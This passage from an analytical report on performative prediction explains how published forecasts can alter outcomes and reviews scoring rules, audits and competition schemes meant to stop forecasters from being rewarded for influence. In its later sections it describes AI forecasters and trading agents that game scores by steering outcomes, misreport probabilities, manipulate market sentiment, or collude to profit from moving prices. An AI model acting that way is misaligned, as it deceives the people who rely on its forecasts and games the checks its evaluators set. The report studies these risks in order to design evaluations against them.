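| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same runs, with the price | 68.1 |
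| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price therefore achieves about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead over a constant answer of 50%. This is partly because half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, meaning traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain. ForecastBench's own AI runs gained about 16 points from being given the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged.

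Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus reasonably gives these two results more weight because others had singled out both before the analysis.

Dominus describes the comparison as being with the price forecasters were shown, but the test used the due-date price, which was ten days more recent and therefore harder to beat. Against the shown price, the superforecasters' lead in average squared error would be roughly 0.025 instead of 0.017, and fewer than 442 forecasters would probably have fallen significantly short. The evidence that the best forecasters have some skill is therefore a little stronger than the headline result suggests.

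A score near the copier line doesn't prove that anybody copied, since two forecasters can reach the same probability independently. But an evaluator should publish the line next to the scores and recalculate it whenever the set of questions changes. The superforecasters had made all their forecasts in July 2024, but their index still fell by 4.7 points in four months because *C* rose by 36.9%.

### Random trades that lasted for weeks

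If followers push a prediction-market price away from its proper level, other traders can profit by pushing it back. The speed of this correction matters because a reversal test counts whatever remains of the price jump as information. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) measured this speed by making trades based on no information.

They used 817 markets on Manifold, where traders bet play money that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly pushed each market's price up five points, pushed it down five points or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups therefore began at ten points.

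| Time after the trades | Remaining gap | Part reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

A reversal test at 60 days would have counted more than half of the original jump as information. The 95% interval for the 60-day figure is wide, from about 2.9 to 8.2 points, but even its lower end is well above zero.

The trades' effect on prices probably lasted because people treat a market price as evidence. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, part of each push reversed when traders kept their own opinions, but none did when they adopted the market price as their own estimate. The experimental results fit this explanation. When the same question also appeared on Metaculus, giving traders another probability to consult, 47% of the push reversed within a week, compared with 23% for other questions, though a difference that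 large could arise by chance about one time in ten. In markets with more traders, 33% of the push reversed within a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move by five points. In an earlier experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of random racetrack bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, though Camerer had cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes. Real money alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, prices again reverted only partly over the six days they could observe in full.

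In a small market, then, scorers should expect part of a price jump to remain even if the jump contains no information. If an AI forecast moves prices by ten points and three-quarters of the jump remains a week later, the jump has lasted no better than those caused by random trades. The effect of a forecast with persuasive reasoning may last longer than that of an anonymous trade, even if the reasoning is wrong. Actual outcomes are a more reliable basis for scoring, as long as the forecast can't affect them.

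### Epidemic forecasts that prompt a lockdown

Traders who bet on an epidemic hardly affect its course, but a government that reads a forecast may change it within days. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of a large outbreak is 80% without a lockdown and 25% with one, and the government imposes a lockdown if the published forecast is above 50%.

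This example has no *fixed point*, meaning a published forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Any forecast above 50% causes a lockdown, which makes 25% the right answer, while any forecast of 50% or less leaves the country open, which makes 80% the right answer.

A forecaster who publishes 80%, the probability of an outbreak without a lockdown, has an expected Brier score of 0.49. Somebody who knows nothing and says 50% gets a better score, 0.25. If the forecaster had kept the 80% sealed and the government had done nothing, the expected score would have been 0.16. Publishing the warning worsens the forecaster's score because it prevents most of the outbreaks. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without a lockdown avoid the contradiction, but they create other scoring problems.

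Regional epidemics offer better comparisons than national ones. A health agency could release forecasts to some regions a week before others, in random order, and compare infections during that week. This works best if each region makes its own decisions. If the national news reports the early forecasts, people in the other regions may also stay at home, and the measured effect of the announcement will be too small. Delaying a warning can also harm people in the regions that receive it later.

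Where delay would be dangerous, an evaluator can score quantities that the audience has little time to change. Many of the people who enter hospital in the next few days caught the disease before the forecast appeared, so the public's reaction affects their number less than it affects next month's total. It has even less effect on the number of people already infected on the day of publication, which the evaluator can check later with stored blood or sewage samples. These scores show whether the forecaster estimated the epidemic's current state correctly, but not whether it could predict the next two months.

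### Medical predictions that treatment makes true

In medicine, a prediction can cause the outcome that later confirms it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors expect a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients die, the predictions count as correct, and nobody finds out whether any of them could have recovered.

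The patient might have died even with full treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy *transformative* if it changes the outcome and *operative* if it changes only how the outcome comes about. In this report's terms, an operative prophecy has an announcement effect of zero, because *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the same. The medical record looks identical in both cases, so the doctors can't use it to tell which kind of prophecy they made.

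van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with better prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the people whom it would have helped most.

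Doctors often judge such models by a measure called *AUC*. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Suppose that half of the patients have each type of tumour:

| Hypothetical figures | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
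| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new policy, yet the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A helpful model's AUC can fall, as with the pre-eclampsia score, because its warnings look wrong when treatment succeeds.

In this example, checking calibration reveals a problem that AUC does not. The model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, so it may not apply exactly to real hospitals. Losing calibration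 doesn't prove that a model is harmful, because a model that saves lives loses it too, so the hospital has to check whether patients are doing better.

Comparing survival before and after the model is introduced is a weak test, because other treatments and policies change over the same period. In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which caregivers get access to the model. This measures how the model affects patients, and the group without access also serves as a holdout set.

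As an easier alternative, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking separately at patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them despite a poor prognosis from the AI. These cases are valuable, but doctors who disregard a poor prognosis often have a reason. They may have noticed that the patient looked stronger than the data indicated, and good results in this group would then make the model seem more pessimistic than it was.

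A model's influence on treatment can also keep its predictions accurate after better treatment would have made them wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The machines may improve enough to save some of these patients, but a hospital that follows the rule never gets the data that would show it. Hospitals with a different threshold could serve as a comparison if their patients are similar.

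### Technology forecasts that attract investment

A technology forecast can come true because investors believe it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

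Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry built its shared plans around it, and firms expected to lose business if they fell behind the predicted pace. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Its decades of accuracy therefore reflect both insight into what engineers could do and the effect of giving thousands of them the same target. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved if Moore had kept the idea private.

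Most substitutes work poorly here. A forecaster can't release a forecast to half of a worldwide industry and expect the other half not to hear of it. An evaluator could compare the technology with others that had no famous forecast, but forecasters tend to choose promising technologies, which would probably have attracted money anyway. Comparing audiences is slightly more useful. If companies whose investors followed the forecast raised more money than similar companies whose investors didn't, the forecast's influence could plausibly explain part of the difference.

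Short-range forecasts again make it easiest to separate skill from announcement effects. The number of advanced chips made worldwide next year depends largely on factories that companies began building before the forecast appeared, so an AI service that predicts such figures well has shown some understanding of the industry. An accurate forecast for 2040 would be weaker evidence of skill, because investors would have many years to help it come true.

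### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecast might discourage people from voting by making the result look certain. Westwood and colleagues tested this with a game in which 1,171 people each played five rounds. Players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both chosen at random.

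Players voted less often as the forecast probability of winning moved away from 50%. A 70–30 forecast lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points compared with even odds, and a 90–10 forecast lowered it by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting. In a separate survey, people who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read the equivalent probability of winning, 87%, expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote.

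Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, objected that the people in the survey were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, found no evidence for this, but the survey does contain some. People who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's chances at only 69.9%. Both sides are partly right, because these people underestimated the candidate's chances of winning but overestimated the margin.

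It is less clear whether forecasts reduce turnout in real elections. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. The designers of the game replied that saying you will vote takes no effort, and that 93% of people in their own survey had said they would. But the game left out some of the reasons people vote in real elections, since players had no civic duty, party loyalty or campaign worker at the door to persuade them.

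Lower turnout also has to be uneven to change who wins. The game produced no evidence that forecasts discouraged the leading team more than the trailing one. Westwood and colleagues argue that exposure was uneven in 2016, when Hillary Clinton was the favourite and forecasting sites had mostly left-leaning audiences. Gelman supposes that forecasts made their followers 5% less likely to vote and that two-thirds of them were Democrats. If a fifth of voters had followed the forecasts, Clinton would have lost about a third of a percentage point relative to Donald Trump. That is more than Trump's 0.2-point margin in Michigan but less than his 0.7-point margin in Pennsylvania. Gelman says he doesn't know whether forecasts can swing an election, and the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

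Local elections are easier to study because an evaluator can compare many similar races. A service could forecast a hundred council races, publish a random half of the forecasts, and compare turnout and results between the two groups. Differences in timing can also help an evaluator measure announcement effects. Westwood and colleagues cite a study in which turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when they voted after the release of exit polls from the mainland. But exit polls are much more conclusive than forecasts, so this is probably close to an upper limit on a forecast's effect on turnout.

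An evaluator can also score predictions of outcomes that a forecast is less likely to change. If an election forecast mainly affects turnout, it is safer to score a prediction of which candidate eligible adults prefer than a prediction of who wins. The evaluator can check the first prediction with a large survey that includes people who didn't vote.

None of these methods can show whether a forecast changed the result of a single national election. Everyone can read the forecast, and no comparable country is holding the same election without it. Comparing states doesn't solve the problem, because national news moves their results together and voters in all of them have seen the same probabilities. Comparing areas with more and fewer readers doesn't solve it either, because those areas also differ in age, education and politics. A prediction market can show how much the forecast influenced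 traders, but not how many people didn't vote because of it. A forecaster who gave the winner a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 whether the forecast discouraged the loser's supporters, made the winner's supporters complacent or had no effect.

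## Scoring rules that do not reward influence

Suppose that an AI service with many readers forecasts whether a start-up will raise new funding. Investors like to join companies that others expect to succeed, so the forecast affects the result. If the service publishes probability *p*, the true probability becomes

*q* = 0.15 + 0.5*p*.

Raising the forecast by 10 percentage points makes the funding 5 percentage points more likely. The only fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after investors read it, is 30%, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.

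A forecaster who wanted the best Brier score would nevertheless publish 0%. The expected score, where lower is better, is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)² = 0.15 + 0.2*p*.

The first term is the loss from chance, which remains even when the forecast is exactly right. The second is the loss from error.

| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Loss from chance | Loss from error | Expected Brier score |
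|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.1225 | 0.35 |

Publishing 0% instead of 30% halves the start-up's chance of getting the money, from 30% to 15%. This makes the outcome easier to predict, so the loss from chance falls by 0.0825. The forecast's 15-point error adds only 0.0225 to the loss.

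### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider all strictly proper rules, under which the true probability is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. They prove that for any such rule and any fixed point between 0 and 100%, some pattern of influence makes a different forecast score better, even though there is no other fixed point. They also show that, under fairly general assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. It can be one only if a small change in the forecast would not affect how predictable the event is, as happens at 50% under the Brier score.

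The distortion is small when influence is weak. Suppose that changing the forecast by one point changes the true probability by at most *L* points. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the bound found by Oesterheld and colleagues becomes

|*p* − *q*| ≤ *L* × |*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the best-scoring forecast. The error can therefore never exceed *L*/2. If the start-up's fixed point stayed at 30% but *L* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the best-scoring forecast would be 27.5% and the true probability 29.75%. A service with few readers has little to gain from misreporting, and the ordinary Brier score is good enough for it.

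For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but the rule must penalize errors very unevenly. In the start-up example, a rule of this kind that limited the error to one percentage point would penalize the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily at a true probability of two-thirds as at one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits the error this tightly has a similar imbalance. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to report some probabilities much less accurately than others. With three or more outcomes, such as whether a share will rise, fall or stay within 1% of its price, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

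### Good calibration without foresight

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much about the events it forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can still match the outcome after people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, however strongly or abruptly people react.

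Before each forecast, the program checks its past errors on similar cases for which it gave similar probabilities. It raises the forecast if events happened more often than predicted and lowers it if they happened less often, until the relevant past errors cancel out. After many rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the earlier rounds' rules at random for each new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the way people react to a given forecast doesn't change over time, but the method doesn't require knowing why they react.

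Perdomo gives a case in which such a forecaster is calibrated and almost useless. Readers' reactions raise the event's probability one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or less, and lower it one point below any forecast over 50%. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can toss a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The true probabilities are then 51% and 49.1%, so the event happens 50.05% of the time on average, which equals the average forecast. No test that treats nearby forecasts alike can detect the one-point errors. The expected Brier score is about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%, while a published forecast of 0% would have scored 0.01.

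Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such settings should steer events as well as predict them accurately. For someone measuring skill, it matters more that good calibration is weak evidence of foresight. Without any information about the companies, an AI stock-picker could record how often its "60%" picks beat the market after followers had bought them, then adjust its stated probabilities to match. Similarly, the hospital in the cancer example could have restored its model's calibration by lowering the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours to 30%, while patients continued to miss the treatment that would have helped them.

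### Fixed pay and audits

One way to avoid rewarding a forecaster's influence is to stop rewarding accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecaster who faces audits and a penalty for any misreport an auditor catches. The start-up example fits Chan's "drift" model if the chance of funding without a forecast is 30%, because publication then moves the probability halfway from 30% to the forecast.

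Suppose that the chance of getting caught is the square of the gap between the published forecast and 30%, and that the fine is *c* points on the Brier scale. The forecaster minimises

0.15 + 0.2*p* + *c*(*p* − 0.3)².

For a fine *c* of at least a third of a point, the forecaster's best choice is *p* = 0.3 − 0.1/*c*. A fine of 1 point, the difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores, produces a forecast of 20%, and a fine of 5 points produces 28%. No finite fine produces exactly 30%, because a small enough lie is so unlikely to be caught that the gain from influence exceeds the expected fine.

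Chan proposes paying a fixed fee in place of the score and keeping the audits. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable event, and any positive fine makes 30% the best report. This also works when the evaluator does not know the direction of influence. In a second model, near-certain forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, for example because a favourite's supporters stay at home. Under an ordinary score, the forecaster would move its reports towards 50% instead of away from it, so an evaluator who assumed the wrong kind of influence would correct the forecasts in the wrong direction.

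The penalty is difficult to audit. Chan acknowledges that it requires knowing the true probability, and that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one. An auditor of a public stock-picking service could more realistically check whether the service published what its model had concluded. The service would have to let the auditor rerun the model from saved records, and record the model's estimate before any step that considered how readers might respond. If the model had learned to produce influential picks from the start, there would be no separate honest estimate for the auditor to find.

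Someone must also pay the fine. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm, but a regulator or a contract could impose it on the company. The company would have to charge a flat subscription and own none of the shares it recommended, since a profit from those shares would again reward influence. But a service that earns the same fee for good and bad forecasts has less reason to spend money on research.

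### Forecasts conditional on the response

A forecaster can instead give a separate probability for each way people might respond, such as one epidemic forecast with a lockdown and another without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the probability of the outcome given each response doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome. If the forecast could affect the outcome in another way, there will be situations in which no correct forecast exists.

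For a stock-picking service, the response would be followers' buying. The service might say that a share has a 52% chance of beating the market over 60 days if followers buy less than 1% of a normal day's volume, and a 58% chance if they buy more than half of it. Evaluators would need brokerage records to know which forecast to score. News that makes followers buy and also raises the price by itself would make their buying seem to affect the price more than it does. Randomly varying how many subscribers receive each pick would help evaluators account for this.

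Even when the conditions hold, ordinary scores can reward a forecaster for lying about the response that people don't choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In a business version of it, a company must launch one of two products and will choose the one with the better forecast. Product A has a 50% chance of success and product B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster causes the company to launch A and gets an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for A and 25% for B causes it to launch B and gets 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false forecast for A isn't penalized because A is never launched, and only the accurate forecast for B is scored.

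Boeken and colleagues prove more broadly that if people may respond to forecasts in any way, no nontrivial ordinary scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is correct even for the response people choose. Honest forecasts might always lead people to the option whose result is harder to predict, in which case a dishonest forecast would score better. An evaluator must therefore either know more about how people respond or use a different kind of score.

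If the evaluator knows that the company will choose whichever product has the higher expected benefit, it can pay the forecaster according to the benefit the launch produces, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Honest forecasts then earn 0.5 on average, and the lie that gets B launched earns 0.25. But a forecaster who said 90% for A and 10% for B would also earn 0.5 on average, because A would still be launched. To reward accuracy too, the evaluator can add a small bonus for a good Brier score. The bonus must be smaller than the gap in expected benefit between the products, here 0.25, so that the forecaster never earns more by getting the worse product launched.

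A public stock-picker could receive a share of its followers' profits. If the payment covered only early followers, it would reward the stock-picker for pushing up prices. Counting every follower's profits and losses until all of them had sold would largely prevent this, because one follower's gain from the higher price would be another's loss. The stock-picker could still benefit if its followers sold to outsiders at inflated prices. Followers also buy different amounts at different times, so they don't behave like one company with a known goal.

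The other solution keeps the loss from error and removes the loss from chance. In the start-up example, a forecast of 0% would then have an expected loss of 0.0225 and a forecast of 30% would have none, so honesty would win. The evaluator doesn't know the true probability but can estimate the loss from repeated cases. If *n* comparable events follow the same forecast *f* and the same response, and a fraction *r* of them happen, the estimate is

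(*r* − *f*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in *r*. Boeken and colleagues show that this estimate is right on average with as few as two events, which is enough to give the forecaster the right incentive. With 100 start-ups, a forecast of 0% would typically produce an estimate of 0.0225, give or take 0.011, so the method would usually detect the error.

Shares are less suitable because no two companies are identical. An evaluator could pool all the picks the service rated at 60% and apply the formula to the group, but this would only test whether about 60% of them succeeded. A service could pass by giving every share the same average probability, so although the score would no longer reward influence, it would hardly reward information.

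### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the part of the loss that is due to chance by comparing forecasters with each other. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average score of its rivals. If one forecaster makes the event easier to predict, all of their scores improve equally and the gain cancels out, leaving only the difference in accuracy.

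Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted chance of dying above 70%. For one type of patient, 90% die without the extra care and 20% die with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care and has an expected Brier score of 0.13. Any forecast high enough to trigger the care would have an expected score worse than 0.41.

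Asking for separate forecasts with and without the care doesn't solve the problem if there is only one forecaster. It could truthfully forecast 90% without the care and falsely forecast 95% with it. The unit would then withhold the care, and the forecaster would score 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get for honest forecasts.

If an honest rival joins and forecasts 90% without the care and 20% with it, and the unit believes the more hopeful forecast for each option, the unit gives the care. The liar's forecast of 95% then gets an expected Brier score of 0.72 against the rival's 0.16, so the liar finishes 0.56 behind. If both forecasters had lied, either could have gained by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that the decision-maker always chooses the best option in equilibrium, when no forecaster can do better by changing its own report. Among scores that treat all forecasters and outcomes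 alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee that result.

Competition also solves the problem in the start-up example if investors respond to the average of the two forecasts. If one forecaster publishes 30% and the other 0%, the average is 15% and the true probability becomes 22.5%. The first forecaster is off by 7.5 percentage points and the second by 22.5, so the second's expected score is 0.045 worse. In this example, 30% is the best choice whatever the rival publishes.

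This protection disappears if investors read only one of the forecasters. Suppose the influential forecaster publishes 0% and its unread rival publishes 30%. The true probability becomes 15%, so they tie, each off by 15 points. The influential forecaster loses only if its rival anticipates the lie and publishes a forecast closer to 15%. AI stock-pickers have very unequal followings, so a fair competition would require them to share an audience, perhaps through an app that showed only the average of their forecasts.

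Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with one artificial user, eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Ordinary training rewarded models for accuracy about whichever action the user chose. These models became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about the full set, and the user's benefit stopped growing. Models trained in competition kept getting more accurate about both, and the user did better. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The most successful version compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, and it worked faster than removing the reward for influencing the user. The results are encouraging, but the simulation was much simpler than a market with many investors and thousands of shares.

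Hudson's proofs also assume that all the forecasters know the same facts. If a rival knew nothing and always answered 50%, its Brier score would be 0.25 for every event. Subtracting that constant wouldn't change the better-informed forecaster's incentives, so it would again gain from making events predictable. A stock-picker would therefore need at least one equally well-informed competitor forecasting the same shares at the same time. Similar AI models may suit this purpose well, although their shared errors make them poor independent checks on one another. But if both models make the same mistake, neither loses anything, and if their owners collude, they can divide the profits from moving prices.

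### Which outcome a forecast should match

These remedies don't all have the same goal. Chan's audits penalize departures from what would have happened without publication, while the score based on repeated cases rewards a forecast that matches what happens after it is published. Both lead to 30% in the start-up example, but they often favor different forecasts.

Suppose a share would rise 1% if no forecast were published, and each percentage point of forecast return adds 0.8 points to the actual return. A sealed forecast should be 1%, but a published forecast is correct only at the fixed point of 5%, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. If readers reacted more strongly, and each point of forecast return added 1.2 points, the only fixed point would be −5%. To be correct, the forecaster would then have to predict a fall in a share that would have risen without a published forecast.

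Oesterheld and colleagues still favour fixed points as a standard of honesty, because readers can't use a forecast to make decisions if the true probability can be far from the published one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on forecasts that change what they predict, gives the example of a driving route that becomes congested because an app recommends it. Drivers want to know how long the journey will take after other people have seen the recommendation. The survey describes the field's aim as building models that do well on the data they bring about.

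*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also aims for the fixed point. It considers ranges that should contain the true outcome a stated proportion of the time, such as 90%. It recommends retraining a model until its predictions nearly match the outcomes they produce, then using fresh data to set the width of the ranges. Any shortfall from the stated proportion is at most proportional to the model's remaining distance from the fixed point, plus the usual error from limited data.

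The main objection to judging forecasts only by whether they stay accurate once published is that a forecast can pass by causing the harm it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to do so, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each is accurate after readers react to it. The 10% and 90% forecasts also have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. This standard therefore doesn't distinguish a forecaster who keeps the bank safe from one who probably ruins it.

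Warnings pose a related problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask an AI system about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. A fixed-point standard would penalise these warnings, but scoring them against what would have happened without publication, as with the counterfactual oracle, would not.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a wider disagreement between researchers who want to use the influence of forecasts for good and those who want to reduce it. Using this influence can make forecasts less credible, because the forecaster's values start to shape them, but trying to eliminate it can mean giving up benefits, such as an accurate health warning that changes people's behaviour.

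I think the right target depends on who uses the forecast. Buyers of private forecasts need to know what would happen without publication, while readers of public ones need the fixed point, a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. A stock-picking service could serve both by publishing a forecast that allows for readers' reactions and sealing another that doesn't. An evaluator could check the published forecast against the outcome of every published pick, but could check the sealed one directly only for picks the service withheld at random.

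### What a system learns from realised returns

The choice of target matters most when developers use the score to train an AI system, because the system will change its behaviour to improve its score. Some trading models already learn from *realised returns*, the gains or losses that their decisions actually produce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes one such model, Alpha-R1, which uses the returns of its portfolio to learn which market signals to rely on.

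Training a system on live returns from its published picks can reward influence, whereas training on old prices can't. Suppose one pick is a large company whose shares would gain 2% without publication and 2.2% with it, and another is a small company whose shares would gain nothing without publication and 4% with it. A system trained on realised returns would learn to favour picks like the second, although only the first showed any skill. It could learn this without any information about its followers, because small companies' shares would jump more after publication, as they did after Jim Cramer recommended them.

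*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) found that a simulated trader could learn to increase its profits by influencing market sentiment.

Influence-seeking forecasts can also appear when nobody trains for them. Hudson points out that a model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, taking into account the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Competition between companies can have a similar result. If a service tries ten versions of its model and keeps the one whose picks gained most, it may be selecting for influence even if every version trained only on old data. A model that learned to maximise returns in historical data might also pursue that goal in a live market, where it could raise returns by moving prices. *When Predictions Shape Reality* adds that companies with enough "performative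 power" can use their predictions to steer people towards outcomes that earn the company more.

The training method can matter as much as the score. In the start-up example, suppose a model first publishes 0% and developers then retrain it to match the observed frequency of 15%. Publishing 15% raises the frequency to 22.5%, so the next version publishes 22.5%, and the one after that publishes 26.25%. The forecasts approach 30%. In each round, the developers take the latest outcomes as given and choose the forecast that would have had the best Brier score on them. If they instead try many forecasts and keep whichever gets the best Brier score after publication, they will end up at 0%.

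Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this kind of repeated retraining leads to fixed points without favouring the ones that make events most predictable. This is safer than rewarding influence directly, but the forecasts still influence events. For the share that gains 0.8 points for each point forecast, retraining would move the model's forecast from 1% to 5%, and four of those five points would come from readers reacting to the forecast.

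Developers could reward skill alone by training only on sealed picks, but the signal from these is very weak. In the invented example, detecting the service's skill takes hundreds of times as many picks as detecting the jump. A system trained on short-term returns from published picks would therefore probably learn to move prices long before it learned to judge companies. Developers could get a clearer signal by training the model to forecast company profits for quarters that have already ended.
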